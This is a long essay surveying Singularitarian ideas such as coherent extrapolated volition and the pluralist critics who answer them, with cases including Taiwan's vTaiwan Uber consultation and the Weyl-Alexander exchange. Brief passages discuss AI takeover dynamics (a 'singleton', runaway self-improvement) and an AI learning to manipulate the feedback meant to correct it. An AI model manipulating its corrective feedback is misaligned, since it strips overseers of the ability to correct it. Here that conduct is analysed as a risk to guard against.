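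Yudkowsky didn't stay confident in the plan for long. The 2004 essay says that it is "already obsolete" and that he might scrap the idea within a year. In a message to the mailing list that June, he stressed that the extrapolated volition might change its own procedure or write some code other than a Friendly AI, his name for an AI that reliably does people good. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky and others edited, keeps the idea but recommends it only to someone "extremely confident" that they can aim an advanced AI at complicated targets. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he judged it far out of reach for a first attempt. So he still regards it as a good answer to what one should ask of a superintelligence, but he now wants nobody to build one.

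### Outsiders

The defenders' last argument is that people outside the universities took the idea seriously when most academics did not. Chalmers writes that although Good was an eminent academic, his article was little appreciated, and most of the later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He called the academic resistance "a shame". Chalmers, a leading philosopher, himself owed the word "singularity", and the occasion for writing about it, to people outside the universities. He had been thinking about an intelligence explosion since he was a graduate student in the early 1990s, but he first came across the word on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He developed his ideas for a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit and then for the paper.

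Yudkowsky's sources were also unconventional. He started thinking about volition after reading Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, and told readers to "blame the next billion years on" Egan. He says anime or webcomics might equally have changed a programmer's mind. It would be odd to accuse these people of lacking imagination or following academic fashion.

Eden helped to organise academic conference sessions on the singularity in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010, and then to put together a 2013 book in which a critic's rebuttal follows each essay. He complains that opponents try to make the debate seem illegitimate, often by refuting the plot of *The Terminator*. He says serious writers fear indifferent machines, not malicious ones, and quotes Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns the earth and then parts of space into factories. Eden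 admits that accounts of the singularity differed so much that he and his colleagues had doubted whether the idea was coherent. He also grants that making AI "friendly" runs into moral disagreement, since some people think morality requires an equal distribution of wealth and others think it requires an oppressive caliphate.

Eden reports that none of the speakers at the conferences argued for ignoring the risks of AI. That is weak evidence, because people who think the subject worthless are unlikely to attend. The rebuttals in the book are better evidence, as is the symposium on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers counted about fifteen of its 26 contributions as supporting or sympathetic to the idea of a singularity and about seven as wholly sceptical. Nine of the contributors were academic philosophers, eight were AI researchers, and only one, Arkady Plotnitsky, represented cultural studies. Plotnitsky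 was among the sceptics, and Chalmers names him as one of three who engaged with the premises in detail. He objected that brains and evolution may be too complex for anyone to reproduce in the time forecast. Most of the critics in this debate don't attempt to dispute the forecast itself, as he did.

The claim to be outsiders has weakened with success. According to a university record, Chalmers's *The singularity* has 427 citations and has encouraged philosophers of mind to take the subject more seriously. The claim also fits poorly with Eden's defence, which stresses the idea's deep roots in traditional philosophy. And a group can welcome people whom universities ignore while its members all read a rather narrow range of books. Someone who joined the mailing list with a theory of self-improving code could expect a hearing, but it is harder to say how members would have received a theory about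 something outside that shared reading, such as taro.

Chalmers made his best defence of the subject, which doesn't depend on anyone's credentials, in reply to two of his commentators, Drew McDermott and Daniel Dennett. They thought there were more important things to discuss, such as environmental catastrophe or our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. This argument against dismissing the subject is very hard to fault, and it also supports taking the critics seriously. If there is a 1 per cent chance that Yuk Hui or Noelani Arista has seen something important that the engineers have missed, a hundred people should be working on that too.

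## The pluralist case: powerful AI without a single future

Some people already try to take powerful AI as seriously as the Singularitarians do, and the variety of human aims as seriously as Hui or Arista. Several have worked for AI companies. They accept that AI may transform the world, but reject the idea that it must have a single goal, be a single system or follow a single path. These pluralists disagree about how powerful AI will become. Two write from "the brink of Singularity", while others think today's AI has more in common with libraries than with minds.

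### One intelligence, a few owners

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) attack the vision of AI that the leading laboratories fund, which they call "actually existing AI". They reconstruct it from the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI group. Developers who share this vision measure machines against people and try to build machines that surpass them. They also prize autonomy, so they consider a machine more intelligent the less help it needs. In practice, the money and the decisions end up with a small group of engineers.

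The wish for autonomous machines helps to concentrate power. If a machine gets credit only for what it does alone, its makers have a reason to give it as much computing power as they can and to keep people out of its work. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, which had about 150 people, or nearly $7 million per person. Siddarth and colleagues say that Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had roughly the same ratio of investment to staff in 1975. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gosplan decided what a whole country's factories would make, while OpenAI was developing a product.

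Their economic argument, about machines that are only about as good as people, is more original. Suppose a call-centre worker earns $20 an hour, a machine can do her job for $19, and the best other job she can find pays $15. If the firm replaces her, it gains $1 an hour and she loses $5, leaving the two of them $4 worse off overall. A much better machine might save enough to outweigh her loss, and a machine that did something no person could do before would not take anyone's job. So human parity, which laboratories often announce as their target, may be the least useful target. They prefer the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and gives medical researchers something new to work with.

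This argument depends on how long machines stay near the human level, and Singularitarians expect them to pass it quickly. AlphaFold came from DeepMind, whose founder wanted to "solve intelligence", so engineers with a grand aim have still built useful, specialised things.

Siddarth and colleagues want technology that complements people and involves them in choosing its goals, with many approaches building on one another. A video call, for example, lets a grandmother in Manila see her grandson in Madrid without imitating any human ability. Siddarth and colleagues call their vision "an ecology rather than an eschatology" and trace it to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, which Lanier also admired. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had learned from Wiener, called for "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960 and funded the project that grew into the internet. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who wanted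 computers to strengthen people's collective intellect, demonstrated windows and the mouse in 1968.

They admit that they can't measure the combined value of these projects. The history shows that people can build important technology without trying to imitate a mind, but not that attempts to imitate one will fail. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a similar complaint to AI researchers. It points out that scholars still dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean, which makes them a poor single goal for a whole field.

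### Taxis in Taiwan

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft and one of Siddarth's co-authors, developed these ideas with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Their book *Plurality* (2024), which they wrote with many contributors and released without copyright, is about technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. The title is a reply to Kurzweil. Tang had ended an earlier short poem by asking readers to remember, when they hear that the singularity is near, that "the Plurality is here".

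Tang came from g0v, a group of volunteer programmers who supported the Sunflower Movement students during their 2014 occupation of Taiwan's parliament. The government then asked the group for help, and the volunteers set up vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws. In 2015 they used it for a dispute about Uber. Taxi drivers complained that Uber drivers ignored the rules taxi drivers had to obey, while many passengers preferred Uber.

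The organisers used a program called Pol.is, in which participants read short statements and clicked to agree, disagree or pass. They could add statements but couldn't reply to other people's, which gave them little chance to insult one another. The program put people who voted alike close together on a map, where everyone could see the two main camps and the statements that appealed to both. Anyone who wanted a statement to do well had to write something the other camp could accept. After about four weeks, officials brought the points of agreement, such as insurance for passengers and fair treatment of taxis, to a broadcast meeting with Uber and the taxi companies.

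In 2016 the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that passengers could book through an app and that didn't have to be yellow. The consultation had produced usable rules, but it didn't fully settle the conflict with Uber. After a dispute with the government over fines, Uber stopped its service for about two months in 2017, then returned in partnership with licensed car-hire firms.

The developers of Pol.is later proposed scoring each statement by multiplying the camps' rates of agreement, which illustrates the method's unusual emphasis on agreement across camps. Suppose one camp has 80 per cent of the participants and the other has 20. A statement supported by 90 per cent of the large camp and 10 per cent of the small one gets 74 per cent of all votes, more than a statement supported by 70 per cent of each. But when the rates are multiplied, the divisive statement scores 0.09 and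 the shared one 0.49. This gives small camps some of the protection that Yudkowsky removed from the core of his own design. Tang described the Uber result as "coherent blended volition", a phrase that Ben Goertzel had adapted from Yudkowsky.

This protection has limits. Pol.is usually sorts people into two to five groups, so a people who make up 2 per cent of the population may be absorbed into a larger group. The Uber consultation was also an easier test than one on relations with China would have been, because nearly everybody wants a safe, cheap ride home. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, warn that research on improving democracy with AI makes strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. The Uber consultation relied on one such assumption, that officials would act on the result although nothing obliged them to.

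Siddarth and colleagues report that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people have used vTaiwan or Join, the government's own participation site, but only a few thousand took part in the discussion about Uber. They also give a Taiwanese example that has less to do with opinion, in which thousands of residents and businesses pooled readings from their own air sensors and got a better picture of air quality than the official stations provided.

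### Sewing instead of seeing

People in the two camps could accept the taxi rules without changing their minds about Uber. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should aim for this sort of result. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they say they speak only for themselves. They take their main image from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" rather than to getting a clearer view of something true and deep.

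Leibo and colleagues object to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree. They find it in much thinking about AI safety, and their main example is coherent extrapolated volition. People who accept the axiom tend to see disagreement as a sign that somebody has made a mistake. Leibo and colleagues think people also disagree because they have different interests and ways of life, and will continue to do so.

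They call the assumption an axiom because they think a theorist can drop it and still have a consistent theory, as mathematicians found with Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. On a flat page, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, a triangle that joins the North Pole to two points on the equator a quarter of the way round from each other has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Both geometries are consistent, but the flat one gives the wrong course for a flight across the Pacific.

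Evidence should decide which assumption suits human beings, and Leibo and colleagues cite research in which people still disagree after more education and more time to think. This doesn't refute the axiom, which concerns ideal conditions that no experiment has come close to. But companies release AI systems under ordinary conditions, where people will keep disagreeing whether or not the axiom is true.

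Leibo and colleagues would replace the goal of aligning AI with human values with that of appropriate behaviour, meaning behaviour that follows the norms of a particular setting. A mildly rude joke may be fine from a program that helps comedians and unacceptable from one that helps people with their printers, even if the same model runs both. People learn norms largely from one another's approval and disapproval, and often can't tell which ones matter. A child whose parents scold her equally for stealing and for putting her elbows on the table can't tell from the scolding which rule society could do without. People can also cooperate under shared norms without sharing values, as members of a parliament do when they pass laws together by keeping to the rules of debate and accepting the vote.

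Four principles follow for the design of AI:

- A system should know its setting, including the place, the local customs and the roles of the people present.
- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within the limits of the wider society.
- A system should keep learning from approval and disapproval after its release.
- Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over it.

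Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that giving a machine so much context reduces people's privacy. But they argue that without that context, companies have to make a chatbot bland enough to be acceptable to the least tolerant person who might use it.

They go too far when they treat even facts as products of a culture's rules of evidence and decline to assume agreement on any kind of question. Insulin lowers blood sugar in every community, even though communities differ in whom they trust about medicine. They soften this position by separating disputes that better information might settle from clashes between ways of life.

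A harder problem is that a society can hold together at the expense of some of its members. American politicians kept the peace for decades by compromising over slavery, and their compromises were appropriate by the norms of the people who could vote. A machine that learned its norms in Georgia in 1800 would have begun by accepting slavery, like Yudkowsky's programmer of that year, although it could have changed as the people around it did. Leibo and colleagues say that their approach doesn't mean "anything goes", because coexistence often depends on shared procedures and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They also accept that force sometimes holds people together, as when the American government enforced desegregation. But somebody first had to decide that segregation was wrong, even in places where local norms accepted it.

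### Machines made of other people's words

Communities can't do much to shape their own AI if every system has learned from the same text. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) consider what this could do to culture. They see a large model as a way for people to use what other people know, like print, a library catalogue or a market, and argue that it is a mistake to think of such models mainly as intelligent agents.

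The most useful comparison is with markets. Someone who buys a tin of tuna doesn't need to know about the weather at sea or the cost of diesel, because the price condenses this information into one number, though it also omits some things, such as the state of the fish stocks. A large model condenses an enormous body of writing in a similar way. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

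A model is more likely to leave out things that people wrote about less often. Suppose 99 per cent of the questions a model receives concern a majority culture and 1 per cent concern a minority. If the model answers 95 per cent of the majority's questions correctly and 20 per cent of the minority's, its overall score is 94.25 per cent. If it got all the minority's questions wrong, the score would fall by only a fifth of a percentage point, and engineers watching the overall score would hardly notice. The example shows how a model could neglect other cultures, as the critics fear, without anyone intending harm.

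Farrell and colleagues leave open whether large models will make culture more uniform. They also imagine collections of models that represent different perspectives and exchange opposing arguments, which might reveal connections that no single person would see. People had the same two expectations of earlier technologies. Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would acquaint people with other ways of living.

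The critics are less convincing when they say that scaling, which means adding more data and computing power, won't turn large models into agents. Developers now build agents from these models and give them long tasks. This doesn't undermine the argument about culture, however, because something can act as an agent and still be a way of organising people, as a company does when it signs contracts and pursues goals.

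In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, both co-authors of the *Science* article, use this view to argue against Vernor Vinge's followers. They say the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, which brought huge markets and bureaucracies that people still struggle to control. They expect the future to be "much messier and more varied" than stories about an all-powerful AI. But this history also complicates the pluralist case, since they write that markets and bureaucracies "devoured older and more intimate forms of social organization", and people in most countries now live with factories, clocks and passports.

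### The slow parts

If AI is a social technology, much depends on the institutions that adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their examples of "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet. They clarify in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

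*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts responses on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisational habits. Many heads of AI companies see the power and ignore the bottlenecks. So do some of their fiercest critics, who think the main way to keep society safe is to slow AI down. Other people know the bottlenecks well and use them to protect existing professions and procedures. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take both seriously, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work on the implications.

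Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery a hundred times faster, the total falls from twelve years to a little over eight. Even instant discovery would leave the eight years of testing. Enthusiasts who promise rapid cures for nearly everything overlook this. Sceptics often do no more than point it out, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make trials faster without making them dangerous.

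They expect AI to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, and the group plans to repeat the test as the models improve. They regard alignment as one of many defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to cope when things go wrong.

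This is pluralism about institutions more than about values. But a country's rules for testing drugs partly reflect how much risk its people think a patient may run for the benefit of others. The same rule may be a bottleneck in one country and a safeguard in another, and an engineer can't tell which it is by measuring the delay it causes.

### A singularity with many worldviews

The most ambitious pluralists took the singularity as their starting point. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) describe it as a long process in which intelligence escapes the limits of biology, beginning with the first tools about 2.5 million years ago. They think people are approaching something like a final event, though they don't claim to know whether one will come. They also think that meeting it as a single, tightly connected civilisation would be dangerous, because a fault in one place can quickly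 spread everywhere.

Their remedy comes from the essayist Nassim Taleb, who calls a thing "antifragile" if it gains from shocks. Species constantly die out, but life as a whole thrives because each failure does little damage to the whole and other species inherit the successes. Veitas and Weinbaum want worldviews to evolve in the same way. Each worldview would consist of modules that other communities could borrow, so a community could copy its neighbours' way of settling disputes without adopting their religion. People would belong to several "virtual states" at once, based on their beliefs. Someone who wanted to send astronauts to Mars, for example, would join others who did. Some people might alter their brains to suit their ideals, eventually producing many species of mind.

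Veitas and Weinbaum compare this with a lost ship that sends out small boats in different directions. If each of ten boats has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding land, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Many boats may not return, and Veitas and Weinbaum likewise admit that their world doesn't promise safety for every individual. It doesn't promise safety for any particular culture either. They value variety because it helps the whole system adapt, but a Hawaiian who regards taro as an elder brother may not want to treat him as a replaceable module.

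### If one system pulls ahead

Variety may not last if one AI becomes powerful enough to ignore everybody else. Nick Bostrom calls a single power at the top of the world's decision-making a "singleton". Whether a small lead could produce one depends on how AI systems' abilities grow. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path six months apart. If their systems' abilities double every year, the leader's system stays about 1.4 times as capable as the other. But suppose each system gets better at improving itself, so that its ability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which the formula makes that system's ability infinite. The leader's system is then 1.5 times as capable as the other a year before it reaches its *T*, and seven times as capable a month before.

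Pluralism could also fail without a winner of that kind. Suppose one of a hundred communities of equal size handed its economy to machines that act without waiting for human approval. If it grew by 10 per cent a year and the others by 1 per cent, it would produce as much as the other ninety-nine combined after about 54 years. The others would probably copy it long before then. Yuk Hui did not resolve this difficulty for societies that choose their own cosmotechnics.

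Siddarth and colleagues reply that central control is largely an illusion. Soviet planners, for example, couldn't see enough of what was happening on the ground, and in practice other people made many of the decisions. Siddarth and colleagues also argue that in any limited time, different kinds of system will be better at different tasks. Both points may be true of a superintelligence without making anybody safe from it, much as cheetahs run faster than people but still depend on them for survival.

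Leibo and colleagues face the danger more directly. They expect powerful agents, human or machine, to seek more power, and would rather build institutions that prevent any of them from dominating than try to remove the desire for power. In case an AI learns to manipulate the feedback meant to correct it, they want many separate sources of feedback that grow stronger under attack. That describes what such a system should achieve but not how to build it. Competition law and alliances between countries restrain the strong, but usually only if people use them before one party becomes stronger than all the others combined.

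Veitas and Weinbaum argue that aggressive competition will stop making sense once everyone has enough food, energy and safety. Their own example of life after scarcity is fashion, where people who no longer needed clothes just for warmth began to use them to show their social standing. Competition for status is milder than a war over land, but only so many people can win it. Some would also use any surplus to expand until it was gone.

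Another weakness of their model is that evolution can continue after a failure only if the damage stays local. If a hundred independent groups each ran an experiment with a 1 per cent chance of destroying everyone, the chance of a disaster would be about 63 per cent. Veitas and Weinbaum recognise that one person with modest means might already be able to make a deadly biological agent. For risks like this, having more independent groups increases the danger. Kapoor and colleagues have a partial answer. They expect capable models to remain widely available whatever anybody decides, so they would focus on helping society withstand failures. That could limit the harm from an epidemic or a cyberattack, but it would not help if a disaster killed everyone.

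All this pushes pluralists towards a common foundation beneath the variety. Veitas and Weinbaum want a shared platform that maintains abundance for everyone. Leibo and colleagues would let many local systems develop from one base model, whose provider would keep the basic safety rules. Siddarth and colleagues set human rights as the outer limit. A Singularitarian could fairly say that these are single solutions too, and ask who enforces them. The pluralists' best answer is that people can still change them. Taiwan's government, for example, could rewrite its taxi rules next year. But nobody yet knows how to give people the same power over rules that a superintelligence enforces.

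## Do the movement's abstractions absorb objections?

Several critics think Singularitarians absorb objections by restating them in the theory's own terms and carrying on as before. This matters because people who want to change the rules a powerful machine follows first have to get their objections heard. But anyone who answers an objection has to put it into words they understand, so the criticism holds only if the restatement leaves out part of the objection.

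### Learning to read

Philip Agre (1997), in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, describes how this happened to him. He earned a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. He was writing about AI research in the 1970s and 1980s, not about Singularitarians, and the programs he criticises had little in common with today's, which learn from enormous amounts of data. But he describes from his own experience the habit that critics accuse Singularitarians of.

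Researchers in Agre's field took an idea seriously if somebody could formalise it, that is, define it precisely enough for a computer program to use. Many of them regarded philosophy as a failed project and the social sciences as sterile, because neither had such a method. If a critic disliked their definition of reasoning, they invited him to invent a better one and promised to listen once his program worked. If he objected to formalising as such, they concluded that he preferred vagueness. Agre says even the most scholarly critics could expect to hear that they had missed a basic point.

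Agre's main example is the word "planning". An influential 1960 book defined a plan so broadly that it covered any layered process that controls the order of a creature's actions. Researchers who built planning programs usually meant something much narrower, a set of steps that the machine works out in advance and then carries out. A critic might say that people don't make breakfast by following a plan, meaning that they don work out the steps in advance. A researcher who takes "plan" in the broad sense will think she is denying that making breakfast has any order, which would be absurd, since bread has to be toasted before it is buttered. If she then writes a program that makes breakfast without working out the steps in advance, he can call that planning too and tell her it isn't new. Agre came to see the demand for a working alternative as a trap, because it requires people to express their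 disagreement with a language in that same language.

Agre had the habit himself. He had studied little except mathematics and computing, and he read every book as a description of a mechanism, so he could not make sense of the philosopher Martin Heidegger. He was also filling notebooks with details of his daily life, including small recurring nuisances he called hassles, such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit while he washed up. The more he wrote down, the less his days resembled the planning described in the research papers. He made progress with the philosophers when he stopped translating them and learned their vocabulary as they used it. He remembers a kind of vertigo, because for some time he was speaking a language without knowing what sort of meaning it had.

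His attempt to turn all this into software went less well. His fellow student David Chapman, with some help from Agre, wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to events instead of planning ahead. They had hoped for a clear alternative to the usual methods, but Pengi had an overhead view of its whole world, as the older programs did, and no body to give it a particular location there. Agre decided that the people who saw nothing new in such work were partly right and partly wrong, and that it took great effort to find out which parts were which. He gave up on revolutionizing the field and advised critics to work out what practical problems a mistaken idea should cause, then look for those problems in the programs.

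One man's memoir can't show how common the habit was, and Agre's own case counts somewhat against him, since military research money supported him while he read literary theory. The trick with the two meanings is easy to recognise elsewhere, though. "Optimise" can mean maximising a measurable quantity or just choosing whatever one prefers. A critic who says that a good life isn't something to optimise means the first. Someone who replies that she must then be optimising for something else has switched to the second, and so no longer addresses her objection.

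### Ten people and a river

In an invented example, an engineer proposes to dam a river that a hundred people live beside. Ninety of them would like the electricity. The other ten believe the river is kin and must not be priced.

The engineer wants to be fair, so he asks everyone what the dam is worth to them. The ninety say $100 each, or $9,000 in total. He asks the ten how much money would make up for the loss of the river. If they said $500 each, the dam would win by $9,000 to $5,000, and they would have to say $900 each to tie. But they refuse to name a figure, and he has to enter something. If he enters zero, they count for nothing. If he enters infinity, any one of them can block any scheme, and the arithmetic breaks down once somebody else puts an infinite value on the electricity. He might hold a vote instead, which the ten would lose by 90 to 10.

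Either way, the engineer has recorded the ten's view as a preference, but they were making a claim about the river. If that claim is true, it is true for the ninety as well. Similarly, if a juror says that the main witness is lying and the foreman writes down "one vote for acquittal", he has recorded her vote correctly but left out what the other jurors should consider before they vote. The engineer also answered the ten by adding up prices, which they had said nobody may do to settle the river's fate.

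If he records their view as a claim about who may decide, he can't begin with the vote, because the vote is part of what they dispute. The hundred must first discuss whether the ten have a right to refuse, or whether someone should speak for the river. New Zealand's parliament did something similar for the Whanganui River, which has two official guardians, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori tribes with an interest in the river.

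The ten may still lose. The ninety can reply that ancestry gives nobody a veto over other people's electricity, and that others will soon make convenient claims of kinship with the land to get one. Whether or not these replies are right, they address what the ten said. A right of refusal is also no less formal than a vote, since a lawyer can write either into a set of rules. The engineer's first method was flawed because it had no place for an objection to the method itself.

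### A question about consciousness

Real exchanges are messier. In 2008 Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky talked for nearly an hour and a half on the video site Bloggingheads. The topics listed in *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008) include IQ tests, the "ideology" of AI research, and Clippy, Microsoft Word's former paperclip assistant. The revealing passage is about consciousness, and the LessWrong post *It's like poetry, they rhyme* reproduces it at length.

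Lanier said experience is different from everything people can study empirically. Yudkowsky asked him whether he would have lost or gained something if a "super Dennett", or even a "super Lanier", explained consciousness the next day. Lanier said the question was absurd and missed the point. Yudkowsky then asked how someone who admits he doesn't know what consciousness is can be so sure that nobody could explain it to him. Lanier laughed and compared the conversation to talking with a religious fundamentalist. Yudkowsky replied that the religious attitude was to be ignorant of something and forbid anyone to explain it.

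Agre's account would lead us to expect Yudkowsky, the technologist, to tell Lanier, the critic, that he had missed a basic point, but here Lanier said this to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky did translate Lanier's objection, however. Lanier had said that experience is a different kind of thing, and Yudkowsky treated this as an admission that Lanier didn't yet know how experience works. This turned the objection into a gap in our knowledge that a better theory could fill.

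His question was still a good one. A person can be ignorant of something and know that a certain method won't reveal it. Someone who doesn't know the price of bread can be certain that a thermometer won't measure it, but he can also explain why. Lanier needed a similar explanation. His argument that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience shows that experience exists, but not that nobody can explain it.

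Neither Lanier nor Yudkowsky conceded much. Lanier first denied that consciousness is a machine, then corrected himself and said he didn't know what it was. When he recommended humanism as a better basis for science than the "Hard AI religion", Yudkowsky answered that of course he considered himself a humanist. They never established what either meant by "humanist" or "explanation", and each apparently left thinking the other was the believer.

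### The technocrat who said he wasn't one

In 2021, a similar argument broke out between Glen Weyl and Scott Alexander. Weyl, an economist who later wrote *Plurality* with Audrey Tang, has called Lanier one of his heroes. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, says he was once an embarrassing fan of Yudkowsky.

The argument concerned an older essay, Weyl's *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), which defines technocracy as the view that experts with training in formal methods should do most of the work of government. Weyl designs auctions and voting systems for a living, and he objects to how everyone else gets to speak to the experts, not to formal methods as such. Economists talk to one another in seminars, papers and conversations, but they want to hear from the public through votes, bets, survey answers and "likes". Weyl takes this as a tacit admission that votes and likes don't convey very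 much.

Weyl also thinks critics are mistaken to accuse today's experts of their predecessors' errors. In the mid-twentieth century, city planners cleared old neighbourhoods to build rational ones, and the journalist Jane Jacobs showed that they were destroying the street life that had kept people safe. Planners now routinely study Jacobs. In his view, experts can usually absorb such objections eventually, but often only after a disaster has made them obvious. He expects that the people who notice the next problem early will again be outsiders who don't speak the experts' language. He therefore wants designers to give up some efficiency for "legibility", so that outsiders can understand a system well enough to criticise and adapt it.

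Alexander (2021), in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, replied that Weyl used "technocracy" to cover five different questions: whether a plan comes from above or grows from below, whether rules or somebody's judgement settle cases, whether power is concentrated or shared, whether experts or popular opinion prevail, and whether anyone consults the people whom the plan will affect. Alexander pointed out that mandatory vaccination also involves experts overruling the public, and it worked. Brasília, one of Weyl's main examples of failure, fits Weyl's definition badly because its architect didn't build trial villages and compare them.

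Alexander's strongest argument was his defence of rules against judgement. He writes that in the 1920s, American college deans found that entrance tests were letting in more Jews than they wanted, so they switched to a rounded assessment of each applicant. People who write rules can be prejudiced too, but they can't target individuals as precisely, and everyone can inspect the rules. Critics who prefer human judgement need to say whose judgement they would rely on, which Weyl hadn't done.

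Alexander and Weyl both made concessions. Alexander agreed that the critique of planners was important and that local knowledge is sometimes more useful than expertise. Weyl, in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, admitted that he had got things wrong about the rationalists and hadn't been able to study them very thoroughly. He did not retract his main charge, that Alexander wouldn't justify himself "on terms acceptable to those who think differently from you". Alexander published Weyl's reply as a separate post and offered to do the same for anyone else he criticised. *On Scott contra Weyl*, a commentary on the exchange, distinguishes good technocracy from bad, with surgeons who refused to wash their hands as an example of the bad kind. It finds Weyl's thesis fairly sensible apart from his mistakes about the rationalists.

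Their definitions did not hold up when challenged. Alexander noticed that Weyl drew on *Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist James C. Scott, but used "legibility" in the opposite sense. Scott meant that officials can understand the public, whereas Weyl meant that the public can understand the officials. In the comments, Alexander's best guess was that Weyl wanted expert planners who use very simple ideas and consult people very carefully. Weyl replied with pairs of names, such as Tang and Yudkowsky, or Douglas Engelbart and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and asked whether Alexander really saw no difference between them. Weyl agreed that someone ought to define the difference better. The names would help a reader who already saw what the people on each side had in common, but Alexander was asking Weyl to explain that.

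Weyl's essay had made the task harder by defining legibility as whatever remains when designers have removed everything they can formalise. That definition rules out any formal account of legibility, so no such account could prove the critic wrong. He did give a good example of the gap, though. Economists had proposed a formal test of whether a game or an auction is "obvious" to play, and by that test, he says, chess is obvious and an ordinary conversation is extremely complicated.

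Alexander revealed more about how he listens than about Weyl's position. He trusts people almost completely when they report what they feel, but is very sceptical of what they say about causes and remedies. If a patient reports a side effect, he believes she has the symptom but may suggest that flu is the cause. If an unemployed man is angry and blames immigrants, Alexander respects the anger and looks up the studies on immigration. This is a sensible rule for a doctor. At the river, it would lead him to believe the ten people's grief fully but set aside their claim about who may decide.

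Neither Weyl nor Alexander pursued the part of Weyl's essay that matters most for the singularity. Weyl compares the effort to make powerful AI safe with a "genius dictator alignment problem", the problem of ensuring that a brilliant dictator serves the public. He says that people who believe in democracy try to avoid having a dictator instead of trying to solve this problem. This objection went unanswered rather than being absorbed. Alexander wrote that the section on AI was much worse than the rest and that it would be kinder to pass over it. He could have argued, like Vernor Vinge, that some other country would build the machine anyway, or pointed out that Yudkowsky had designed coherent extrapolated volition so that the programmers would not be dictators. Weyl only referred readers to an article and to a paper he was writing with Divya Siddarth.

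### Admitting a risk and carrying on

An author can also raise the objection himself. Emilio Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays that the heads of AI companies published in the autumn of 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Altman is brief and confident, and Amodei hedges and gives numbers, but Barkett finds the same four rhetorical operations in both:

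- Self-exemption: the author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, and goes on to foresee a doubling of the human lifespan.
- Teleological naturalization: the author presents advanced AI as the next stage of history, so that nobody seems to have chosen it. Altman proceeds from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age and sums up decades of research in the words "deep learning worked".
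- Qualified acknowledgment: the author admits a risk or a limit, says why people will get past it, and returns to the same forecast.
- Implicit indispensability: the author describes a future that people can't reach without companies like his, but doesn't mention investors, competitors or profits.

Qualified acknowledgment, in which a writer admits difficulties before making a strong claim, is the operation closest to absorption. Many careful writers do this too, so Barkett needs a way to tell them apart from the people he is criticising. He asks whether the admission does any "structural work", such as narrowing the claims that follow or introducing a real alternative.

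Altman's essay does badly on this test. In his one paragraph on job losses, he says he does not fear that people will run out of things to do, and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. That is true of people today, but the objection was about the lamplighters who lost their work and still had rent to pay.

Amodei's essay is a harder case than Barkett allows. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical processes, a shortage of data and the constraints that people impose. He then guesses that AI could speed up discovery in biology at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 or 10. He says he is open to a figure of 1,000 years of progress, but he doesn't adopt it. If the five limits are his reason for preferring the lower figure, they have reduced his forecast by a factor of at least ten, so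 they seem to shape the forecast. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes Amodei's optimism look like the result of a calculation. Both could be true, since the limits could be real and also make Amodei sound reasonable.

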